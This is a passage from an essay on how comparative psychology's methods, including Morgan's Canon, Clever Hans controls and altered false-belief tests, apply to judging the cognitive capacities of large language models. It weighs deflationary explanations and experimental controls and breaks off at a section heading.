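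Counting parameters doesn't reliably favour the lower explanation either. The philosopher Elliott Sober has shown that an account that credits an animal with beliefs about beliefs can have fewer adjustable parameters than one that credits it only with beliefs about the world. Mike Dacey, another philosopher, disputes that association is a simple process. Dacey regards "association" as an abstract filler term that many different mechanisms could satisfy, so calling a process associative does not place it low on any scale.

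A better defence of the Canon relies on evolution. On Adrian Currie's reading, ancient traits and traits that evolve easily are likely to be widespread, so an explanation that uses them is more likely to be true of any given species. This makes the Canon a claim about how probable a trait is, regardless of how simple it is.

But Fitzpatrick points out that the evolutionary evidence does not always favour the lower explanation. Chimpanzees have large brains, live in complex societies and are closely related to humans, who think about other minds. These facts make it more likely that chimpanzees do too. Irina Mikhalevich adds that the evidence for how common association is may be partly circular. If researchers count every ambiguous case as association, it will look more common than it is.

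### Which hypothesis has to be beaten?

Comparative psychologists often treat the associative explanation as a null hypothesis that they must reject before accepting any other. Buckner, in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, describes this as the field's standard method. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* compares it to an imaginary rule in evolutionary biology under which biologists could not accept any explanation other than natural selection, however good the evidence, until they had ruled out every plausible story about selection.

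The word "null" comes from statistics, where it has a narrower meaning. A researcher may want to know whether approaching cars make crows drop more nuts on roads. The statistical null hypothesis is that any difference between roads with and without cars comes from other sources of variation, such as the time of day. The researcher can estimate how large such differences usually are, and so can tell whether the observed one is too large to dismiss. "The crow learned it by association" is instead a claim about mechanism, and no comparable calculation would reject it. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss therefore argue that sceptics need to give a reason for treating their own hypothesis as the null.

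The same demand applies to people who want the opposite default. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a system converses coherently and seems to have a view of the world, it is appropriate to credit it with a mind until someone finds a reason not to, as we already do with other people. But people attribute minds readily. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, nearly everyone who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described them as if they had human motives and were, for example, chasing or fighting each other. Our inclination to see a mind in a system is therefore weak evidence that it has one.

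Requiring more evidence for one hypothesis than for another can be justified if wrongly accepting it would have worse consequences. Someone deciding whether a model may work unsupervised can reasonably demand more evidence that it has a capacity than someone choosing an experiment. These consequences are a reason to act cautiously, but they don't make the capacity any less likely.

### Rules written after the fact

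Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee takes food that a dominant rival can't see and leaves food that the rival can see. She may know what the rival sees, or she may follow a rule to leave food alone when a dominant faces it. Now suppose she also leaves food that the rival watched someone hide, although a barrier now blocks the rival's view. The original rule doesn't fit this behaviour, but a longer one does: leave food alone if a dominant faces it or faced it earlier. We can write a rule to fit whatever she does next. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

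Michael Tomasello and Josep Call accepted in 2006 that both kinds of hypothesis fitted the experiments on chimpanzees. They preferred theory of mind, the ability to track what others see, want or believe, because it explained all the results together, while the alternative needed a new rule for each one. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers objected in 2013 that behaviour rules predict a finding only after somebody has made it. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, asks for independent evidence that the proposed alternatives are real, and says it is missing. For a rule about a rival's gaze, such evidence might be a record of how a young chimpanzee learns it.

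The appeal to unification is reasonable, but it depends on both sides limiting the extra assumptions they make. A chimpanzee cannot observe another's seeing and has to infer it from something like the direction of a face, so the theory-of-mind hypothesis also needs a rule about faces. Its advantage is that one inferred state, what the rival knows, can guide many different actions. But its defenders can also add assumptions to explain failed predictions. If the chimpanzee takes food in full view of the rival, they can say that she was unusually hungry. If they explain every failure this way, the hypothesis loses the advantage that Tomasello and Call claimed for it.

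### Does the Canon apply to a trained network?

The evolutionary defence has no obvious counterpart for language models. A model did not inherit a capacity for association from an ancestor, and we can't infer from a survey of vertebrates which processes are common in networks that learn from text. A defender might say instead that models learn crude solutions more easily than sophisticated ones. That may be true, but it needs evidence and probably depends on the task.

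Remembering products is a lower process on Morgan's scale than calculating them, but a network with limited room might learn to calculate more easily. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so a system that looks up the product of any two must store answers for 81 million ordered pairs. Multiplying digit by digit and carrying takes a more elaborate procedure but very little memory. For the 81 products of single digits, remembering is probably easier.

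Morgan's later qualification applies better to language models, because researchers can look for independent evidence inside a model. Keller and Eisenmann describe one such case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas and then Austin.

### "Just" predicting the next token

*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses the mocking label "Justaism" for arguments that language models cannot think because they are "just" something simple. The most common version is that developers train models only to predict the next token, and that a system with such a simple objective cannot be doing anything as complex as thinking.

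Hussain and colleagues reply that by this reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", since natural selection rewards only reproduction. Yet evolution produced creatures with many other goals and abilities. They add that the people who wrote the training text had aims of their own, so a model that represents those aims should predict the text better. The analogy shows that a system shaped by a simple objective needn't be simple, but not that language models are complex in the relevant way, and Hussain and colleagues grant that evolution may have had richer material to work with. Models are also no longer trained only to predict text, since later stages of training have other objectives, such as solving tasks with checkable answers.

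According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an explanation of a model's success makes talk of a capacity unnecessary only if it is incompatible with the model having that capacity and explains the success better than the capacity would.

Explaining a model's output as next-token prediction usually doesn't compete with explaining it by mental states or abilities, such as reasoning. A description of the neurons behind a person's decision does not rule out that the person had reasons. Likewise, a model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has predicted a token, and it may have done so by reasoning logically. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the two explanations do compete when a model reports conscious experience. Training on human descriptions of experience could fully explain why a model produces similar descriptions, whether or not it experiences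 anything.

Next-token prediction is also a poor explanation because it fits every possible output. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, a 2026 essay, points out that GPT-2 and GPT-5 both predict tokens, yet GPT-2 wrote fluent but chaotic English and GPT-5 is a competent coding assistant. Token prediction can't explain this difference because both models do it.

The training objective can still yield predictions about a model's errors once somebody adds detail. For example, a system that has learned from the frequencies of word sequences might do better when the right answer is a common phrase than when it is a rare one. Hussain and colleagues exempt testable hypotheses like this from their complaint, along with research on specific deficits and theoretical arguments that distinguish the form of language from its meaning.

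Some defenders go too far in the other direction and say that people are next-token predictors too. Hussain and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that theories of the brain as a prediction device may describe something not very different. According to the 2026 essay, even if those theories are right, brains predict sensations, movements and the state of the body, which are very different targets from the next token. Knowing that a model and a person both predict something doesn't help much in judging whether they share a process.

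### "Memorised"

The claim that a model has memorised its answers is much better, because it predicts failure on new questions of the same type. Sometimes this prediction is clearly false. Keller and Eisenmann report that models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers choose new problems every year.

Hussain and colleagues find three faults in how critics usually make the claim. The critics often present no evidence of how much the model relied on memory. They do not explain why using memory is incompatible with thinking. They also overlook how much people rely on memory in reasoning tests, where practice improves scores. The last two points count in a model's favour only if the test was meant to measure something memory can supply. A student who has memorised the answers to an arithmetic test has used a real cognitive ability, but not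 the one the teacher wanted to measure.

The memorisation claim becomes vaguer when critics stretch it to cover new successes. If a model solves a false-belief story with new names, critics can say that it memorised the template, and if the plot is new, that it memorised the general pattern of such stories. Grzankowski and colleagues note that nobody has a clear account of how different an item must be to count as new. If the claim is stretched far enough, a model that has "memorised" how to work out what any character believes in any story has simply learned to do it. Memorisation is then no longer an alternative to the capacity, just as a long enough list of behaviour rules would let a chimpanzee do everything that theory of mind was supposed to let her do.

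### "Approximate retrieval"

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has called language models "n-gram models on steroids" that perform "universal approximate retrieval". *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) adopts this description. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often each possible next word followed them in a body of text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word strings, so most never occur in any text, and a plain n-gram model has no counts for them. Retrieval therefore has to be approximate, meaning that the model finds something similar and adapts it.

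Yin and colleagues draw a testable prediction from this idea. A system that relies on surface resemblance should do much worse on a planning problem when obscure names replace the familiar ones but the structure stays the same. They report that performance does fall sharply, though models have improved a great deal since then.

A fall in accuracy on unfamiliar problems would not by itself show that a model relies on retrieving similar examples, because people also reason better about familiar material. The retrieval hypothesis needs to define similarity and predict how large the fall will be, or at least that it will be larger than the human one under the same conditions. If the model retrieves examples that share words with the problem, renaming the terms should make it fail. If it retrieves examples that share the same arrangement of relations, renaming should have little effect, but finding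 such examples is a large part of what Penn and colleagues call analogy. Saying that a model does this would partly describe the capacity for analogy, so it could not be a reason to deny that the model has it.

### Extrapolation from human text

The strongest deflationary hypothesis is more specific than any of these. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) examines experiments in which researchers describe language models as anxious, depressed or addicted. In one, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a twenty-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its answers indicated little or no anxiety, but they indicated high anxiety when the questions followed a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident. When a relaxation text came between the story and the questions, the score fell, though not to its original level.

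GPT-4's scores may reflect a state that resembles anxiety, but the model could also have produced them without such a state by extrapolating from its training text. That text includes textbooks, questionnaires and personal accounts, from which a model could learn how people answer after a trauma and after relaxing. The same doubt does not arise for rats that stop trying to escape from electric shocks, because rats cannot learn this behavior from written descriptions of helplessness.

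This hypothesis makes testable predictions. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers what a person would score after reading the texts. All three said they did not know the study, yet they predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxious state from a continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the successful forecast does not show that GPT-4 lacked the state either, because a model that shared the human process would give the same answers. They audited 43 studies of this kind and found none that had ruled out extrapolation.

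When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment with newer models, the relaxation text lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than in any forecast. They treat this as a reason to look inside that model, not as evidence that it had been anxious.

Extrapolation from human text is a serious alternative explanation for a model's apparent emotions and self-reports, but it is not equally strong for every capacity. A model can predict how an anxious person will fill in a questionnaire without being anxious. To predict what a careful person will write as the product of 4,387 and 9,126, however, it has to calculate the product unless the training text contains it. In this case, extrapolating requires the capacity itself, or something that does the same job. Theory of mind falls between these cases. A model that continues a story about a mistaken character might keep track of what the character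 knows, or might rely on how such stories usually go.

### How much should one test change a belief?

Probability theory shows how to weigh two such explanations without a rule that favours one of them. Bayes' theorem, in a form that suits two rival hypotheses, is:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result given the capacity ÷ chance of the result given memorisation)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model that can track beliefs passes a standard false-belief story with probability 0.95, and a model that has memorised such stories passes with probability 0.90. On an altered story, which looks familiar but has a different answer, the belief-tracking model passes with probability 0.90 and the memorising model with probability 0.30. Someone who starts with even odds should end up as follows.

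| Result | Given the capacity | Given memorisation | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes standard story | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fails standard story | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Passes altered story | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 75% |
| Fails altered story | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 12.5% |

Passing the standard story barely changes the odds, because both kinds of model usually pass it, whereas passing the altered one triples them. Matching that effect would take about twenty standard stories, even if each were an independent test. They would not be independent, since a model that has memorised one famous story has probably memorised the others.

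The Canon can set the starting probability in this calculation. A sceptic who gives the capacity only a 10 per cent chance should move to 25 per cent after the model passes one altered story, 50 after two and 75 after three, again if the stories are independent. An enthusiast who starts at 90 per cent should drop to 56 per cent after one failure and 16 after two. With enough good tests, their starting points stop mattering. Morgan's "in no case", taken literally, does not allow for this, because it requires preferring the lower explanation as long as it remains possible, however improbable it becomes.

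The likelihood ratio depends on which rival explanation is being considered. If the model has learned a flexible template for such stories, it might pass the altered one with probability 0.85, and the ratio would be only 1.06. Passing would then count against verbatim memory but barely against the template, and researchers would need another alteration that the template can't handle.

An explanation written after the result is known deserves less credit for fitting it. Suppose that before an experiment a critic could have written ten equally plausible behaviour rules, each predicting a different result. Under the ten rules taken together, the actual result had a probability of 0.1. If its probability was 0.8 under the hypothesis that the model has theory of mind, the result favours that hypothesis by eight to one, even if the critic later picks out the rule that fits. For the same reason,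 a defender deserves less credit for explaining a model's failure by choosing from a long list of possible obstacles after seeing the result.

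## Which controls show that a success was not produced some other way?

The classic case of a success produced some other way is that of a horse called Hans, who became famous in Berlin in 1904 because he seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked for a sum or a date, Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes trials in which the questioner did not know the right answer.

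In one series, Hans had to tap numbers shown on cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right on 98 per cent of 42 trials. When nobody but the horse could see the card, he was right on 8 per cent of 49. In another series, Hans's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so only the horse could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each trial knowing the answer, he got 29 right. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or unfamiliar conditions cannot explain the difference.

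These trials showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but not how. Pfungst next fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right on 89 per cent of trials when he could see the questioner and on 6 per cent when he couldn't. Pfungst then noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. By making these movements on purpose, Pfungst could get any answer he liked, and when he suppressed them, Hans failed. Hans's errors when the questioner didn't know the answer also fit this explanation. He tapped 14 for 8, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3, all too high, as one would expect from an animal that keeps tapping until it gets a signal.

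Pfungst used the method that Heyes recommends for chimpanzees, which is to name a rival process and then build a condition in which that process and the capacity lead to different answers. The condition has to remove whatever the rival process needs. When Hans wore an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, observers could not tell on 39 of 108 trials whether he had peeped, and he got 72 per cent of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual signal. Hans also gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates in trials meant to exclude help, but his keeper was standing by and knew the weekdays for those four.

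Pfungst concluded that the horse Hans could "neither read, count nor make calculations". His trials show that Hans's successes did not come from counting. They are weaker evidence about what Hans could have learned, since he had always got his carrots by watching people's heads.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar case in AI. Networks that match people's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs can fail when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, which suggests that they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Language models may also take cues from the questioner, much as Hans did. An essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes experienced users who warn that a person's idea of what a model is "will infect the model" through everything they type. Fixed questions, written by someone who doesn't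 know the hypothesis, reduce this risk.

### False beliefs and true ones

Researchers have argued most about such controls in tests of theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version of the classic test in which Sally puts a sandwich on a table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. Asked where Sally will look for it, a child who tracks what Sally believes will say on the table, while a child who only reports where the sandwich is will say under the couch. Both children would give the same answer if Sally had watched the move, so the false belief is itself a control.

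The false-belief test guards against a mistake typical of young children, but a language model may pass it another way. The model has probably read many stories in which a character leaves the room, an object is moved, and the character later looks in the wrong place. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, add that people find the test hard because they must set aside what they themselves know. A model with no perspective of its own may not face that difficulty.

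Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used 40 new tasks, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. In half of them a container has a misleading label, and in the other half someone moves an object while another character is away. After criticism of the first version, Kosinski added three true-belief controls to each false-belief story. They keep most of the wording but remove the reason for the character's mistake. For a bag of popcorn, the four stories and three possible shortcuts give these answers to the question of what Sam believes is inside:

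| Story | Right answer | Repeat the label | Assume Sam is wrong | Report the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bag, labelled "chocolate" | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate | popcorn |
| Same label, but Sam looks inside first | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate | popcorn |
| Closed bag, labelled "popcorn" | popcorn | popcorn | not popcorn | popcorn |
| Labelled "chocolate", but a cousin tells Sam the truth | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate | popcorn |

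None of the shortcuts produces the right answer in all four scenarios. Kosinski also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in a second set of four, in case a model preferred one of the words. In Hu and colleagues' example of a shortcut, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there.

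A longer rule, such as "repeat the label unless the story says that the character looked inside or heard the truth", would still pass. But as with the rules written for chimpanzees, the more such exceptions a rule covers, the less it differs from theory of mind. Replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for further controls to rule out associative learning. They recommend building the case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as animal researchers do.

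To solve one of Kosinski's tasks, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly, two for each of eight stories. Someone guessing between two words would manage this once in 65,536 attempts. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had solved in earlier studies. The GPT-3.5 model davinci-003 solved 20 per cent. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that davinci-003 had scored 93 per cent in the first version of the study, level with nine-year-olds.

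The marking had also become stricter, so davinci-003's fall from 93 to 20 per cent is not clear evidence that shortcuts had produced most of its success. A task counted as solved only if all 16 prompts were answered correctly. A model that gets each prompt right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, would solve 19 per cent of the tasks (0.90¹⁶), while one with probability 0.98 would solve 72 per cent. A modest difference in error rate could therefore produce scores much like those of davinci-003 and GPT-4. Separate scores for each kind of story would be more informative, because a model that repeats labels should fail mainly where the label is misleading and the character knows it is wrong. The comparison with six-year-olds is also loose, since the children had taken other tests.

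### A test with only one right answer

Strachan and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in a test of faux pas, remarks that give offence by accident. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains for her bedroom, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The reader has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to the equivalent question is no in every story of the test. LLaMA2-70B, an open model, did better than people on this test, though it did worse than them on irony, hints and social stories.

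The researchers then wrote three versions of each of six new stories. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, that the speaker did know in another, and neither in the third, neutral version. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to match. LLaMA2-70B said "didn't know" more often in the first version than in the neutral one, so the story had some effect on its answers. But its answers didn't differ clearly between the neutral version and the one suggesting that the speaker knew.

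Strachan and colleagues suspect that the model's high score came from a bias towards attributing ignorance, but the evidence for this is modest. They report a Bayes factor of 0.56, which means the answers were only about 1.8 times as probable if the model did not distinguish between those two versions as if it did.

### One story and its altered version

True-belief controls are one kind of altered item, a test item changed so that the capacity still solves it and a memorised or surface rule does not. Researchers have used the same method on analogy problems by shuffling the alphabet. The best-known alterations of false-belief stories come from Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. One of the original stories, slightly reworded, goes like this:

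> A bag labeled "chocolate" is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She can't see inside, but she reads the label.

In the altered version, Sam can see the popcorn:

> A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it, but its label says "chocolate". The bag is clear plastic, so anyone can see the contents. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label.

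GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent in the first story, where Sam should believe that the bag contains chocolate, and 95 per cent in the second, where she should believe that it contains popcorn. Ullman made seven other changes, four of them to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and John comes back.

| Change | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
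|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
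| The question is what Mark thinks, not John | basket | 99% |

The model answered confidently after the changes, as a model that follows a familiar script would. If the changes had only made it unsure, its probabilities should have been closer to even.

The result for the transparent bag was less clear when Ullman asked about Sam's belief indirectly. The model had to complete "She loves eating" after a sentence saying that Sam was delighted to have found the bag. It assigned a probability of 58 per cent to "popcorn", the correct answer, and 36 per cent to "chocolate". An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported the opposite preference, apparently because the prompt contained an accidental double space. A result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence either way.

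In a reply quoted by *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. Ullman had already argued that such failures should outweigh an average. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised products rather than learned to multiply.

The principle is sound, but the example also shows how an alteration can go wrong, because larger numbers are harder as well as less familiar. Many people who can do long multiplication would fail to work out 213 × 261 in their heads.

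### When people fail the altered items too

Ullman assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find the altered stories easy. Strachan and colleagues gave such stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues point out that the models still did significantly worse than the people. These results leave open how much worse a model must do before its drop in performance means something different from the human drop.

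Comparing the drops in percentage points can mislead. Suppose an alteration lowers people's scores from 98 to 90 per cent and a model's from 80 to 42. On the logistic curve used earlier for the multiplication test, the same increase in difficulty, 1.7 units, produces both drops, because scores near the top of the curve change little. A fair comparison needs items on which people and the model start at similar scores, preferably well below 100 per cent. If the model's score then drops further, the alteration has created a difficulty that affects only the model, or affects it more than it affects people.

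That difficulty may have nothing to do with beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the story in small steps and traced many of the errors about transparent containers to the gap in knowledge mentioned earlier. This helps explain the first row of the table, but not the results when Sam cannot read or when the question is about Mark. Mark moved the cat himself, so asking about him adds no unfamiliar object or physical fact. But Ullman wrote that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which a reader could take as a hint that the cat had moved again.

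Hu and colleagues describe how such hints get into written tests. A child who watches puppets can ignore irrelevant details, but a reader assumes that the writer had a reason to mention them. In one item by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labelled as video. A new engineer reads the label after her boss told her to ignore it. The word "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect somebody to be confused. Shapira and colleagues suspected that training models to be cooperative makes them focus too much on the false label.

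Removing something from the story avoids many of these problems. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reproduces a pair of stories from Shapira and colleagues. In the first, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, Michal moves it to box B, and Natalie returns. In the second, Natalie never leaves. The second story is shorter and requires no knowledge of plastic or labels, yet the right answer changes from A to B. *Brain in a Vat* gives the pair as an example in which ChatGPT answered the first story correctly but failed the second. This failure is better evidence of a shortcut than a failure on the transparent-bag story, though one pair shows little about how often ChatGPT uses the shortcut.

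When an alteration has to add something to a task, Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the extra demands, test each one separately and measure how people do. For the transparent bag, one could ask what a person looking at it would see, without mentioning a label or a belief. If a model answers "popcorn" here and "chocolate" in the full story, it can infer what is visible through a transparent bag, so its error in the full story must have another cause.

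### Has the model seen the test before?

A model can pass a test by recall rather than reasoning if its training data contained the test items or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. One check is whether the items were published after the training data was collected. Kosinski's assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021, the models were trained on text collected before September 2021, and the study first appeared in 2023. The training data is therefore very unlikely to have contained the stories.

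Another check compares published items with new ones that have the same logic. A model that recalls published answers should do worse on the new items. Strachan and colleagues found near-perfect scores on new false-belief stories. They also gave both sets to people, because two sets of items are rarely equally hard. On their test of hints, both LLaMA2-70B and people did better on the new items, which suggests that the new items were easier. A model could still recall the plot of a story when the names and objects are new, so this check doesn't replace altered items.

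Developers can also update a model after releasing it. Hu and colleagues call an update "training away" if it corrects the model on the items it failed without changing how the model works, as if a multiplication program stored the correct answer to every problem it got wrong.

This possibility applies to one of GPT-4's successes. In a story where a cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 correctly completed the text with "popcorn" 99.6 per cent of the time. Davinci-003 had given the wrong answer to Ullman's very similar story about a friend. But Kosinski tested GPT-4 after Ullman's paper had appeared, so the improvement might reflect an update aimed at such stories. Ullman had anticipated this problem in a footnote.

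Hu and colleagues recommend using models whose parameters anyone can download, because such a model stays the same from one test to the next. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examines 41 such models. New items can still show whether a closed model is repeating a stored answer, but only until the developer has had a chance to train on them.

Published results lag well behind current models. The 2026 survey that reports davinci-003's score of 93 per cent also reports that many open models fail trivially altered tasks, but the scores it compares come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reached adult level on questions about what one person thinks another believes, and that Flan-PaLM, a Google model, came close to that level. *CogToM*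 (2026), a newer collection of tests, tests up to third-order beliefs and includes stories in which the reader must trace a misunderstanding to a false belief. GPT-3.5's mistakes with a transparent bag matter to the history of the method, but they are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Researchers can rule out recall by setting a problem that no one has solved yet. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of the question whether P equals NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

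The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Written out in full, either formula has *n*! terms for a table with *n* rows, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 rows. Mathematicians know shortcuts for the determinant in which the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

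Most experts already expected this, so a model could have picked up the right verdict from its training text, but not the proof. The people who set the problem did not know the solution either, so they could not have given it away as Hans's questioners did. Lean's check also does not depend on what anyone hopes to find.

A model could have reached a proof that passes checking in several ways. People may have suggested a promising approach, or the system may have made many attempts and kept one that worked. Blind trial and error is not a serious possibility, because even a proof of 100 steps with ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Something must have guided the search, perhaps a new combination of known techniques or a new idea.

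The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can prove difficult new theorems, but weak evidence that they do so by the same processes as mathematicians. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about theory of mind by imagining a robot whose only rule is to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a dot on its own forehead. Its rule is useless outside that test, whereas whatever produced the proofs solved a problem that people had failed to solve for more than four decades.

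Theory-of-mind tests have no equally clean version of this control, because the author of a story decides what its characters believe and so always knows the answer. The nearest equivalent is to ask a model to predict what real people will do in a future situation, such as a strategic game they are about to play.

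## Which controls show that a failure reflects a missing capacity?

For years dogs seemed to lack part of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things out of sight. In one common test, an experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that has kept track of the treat should search behind the screen, but many did not. According to Voudouris and colleagues, later research traced these failures to the container, which distracted the dogs so much that they followed it instead of the treat.

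In one of the later experiments, the dogs could see where the treat went, so they did not have to infer a hidden movement. They still did worse when the experimenters used a moving container. This shows that the container can cause failures, though not that it caused every failure in the harder test. The case for object permanence in dogs also rests on several other independent tests of it.

### Varying the suspected cause

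The psychologist Euan Macphail thought that mistakes of this sort might account for every reported difference in intelligence between animal species. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he proposed the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He made an exception for humans because they have language. Fish, pigeons and rats score differently on tests, but they also differ in auxiliary factors: what they can see, how they move, how hungry they get and how much they value the reward. Anyone who claims a difference in intelligence has to show that none of these factors explains the scores.

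Macphail's default is the reverse of Morgan's Canon, and it has a similar weakness. Nobody can rule out every auxiliary factor, because a defender of the hypothesis can always suggest another.

In 1960, the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman had already proposed a practical way to test such suggestions, which he called "control by systematic variation." A day without food affects a fish and a rat differently, so an experimenter cannot make them equally hungry, but can test fish at many levels of hunger. If the fish fail at every level, hunger does not explain the failure.

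Bitterman studied reversal learning in fish. An animal learns that one of two colours brings food, the experimenter switches the colours, and once the animal has adjusted, the experimenter switches them again. Rats adjust faster with each switch. Bitterman's fish did not, and changing their hunger or reward made no difference. Later experiments, some from Bitterman's own laboratory, found training conditions in which fish did improve. Varying hunger and reward had correctly ruled them out as causes of the failure, but it could not rule out factors that nobody had varied yet.

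### Three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a language model fail: added task demands, too little computation, and interference between internal processes.

An added demand is something a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model tracks agreement between subject and verb. They can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better English sentence. They can also leave out the question and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024) compared the two methods and found that models often did better without the question. To answer the question, a model has to judge sentences, and a small model may be unable to do this even if it uses verbs correctly, as many young children do.

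The way a model receives text can also add a demand. Many models read long numbers in chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The chunks of the two numbers don't line up by place value, which makes column addition awkward. Voudouris and colleagues report that performance on large sums improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem.

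Too little computation is a different obstacle because it limits work on the task itself. A model that must answer immediately is like a student doing a sum without pen and paper. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more rounds of calculation and lets it reuse earlier results. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations without writing anything down. They gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favored the jars as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it correctly favored the glow sticks.

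That change shows that the model had some process for solving the problem, but not that it equals people, who may need much less computation to reach the answer. A difference in how much computation two systems need to succeed can be a difference of degree.

Interference occurs when a model has a working procedure but another process overrides it. Millière and Rathkopf's example is a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It first memorised the sums in its training data and then developed a general procedure. For a while afterwards, it still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered with that procedure.

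One might object that a procedure so easily overridden is only a fragile competence. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can separate the working procedure from whatever interferes with it. This is a good reply if the question is whether the network has the component at all, but the objection still holds if the question is whether to trust the network's sums, because the answers are wrong either way.

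### When only the humans had practice

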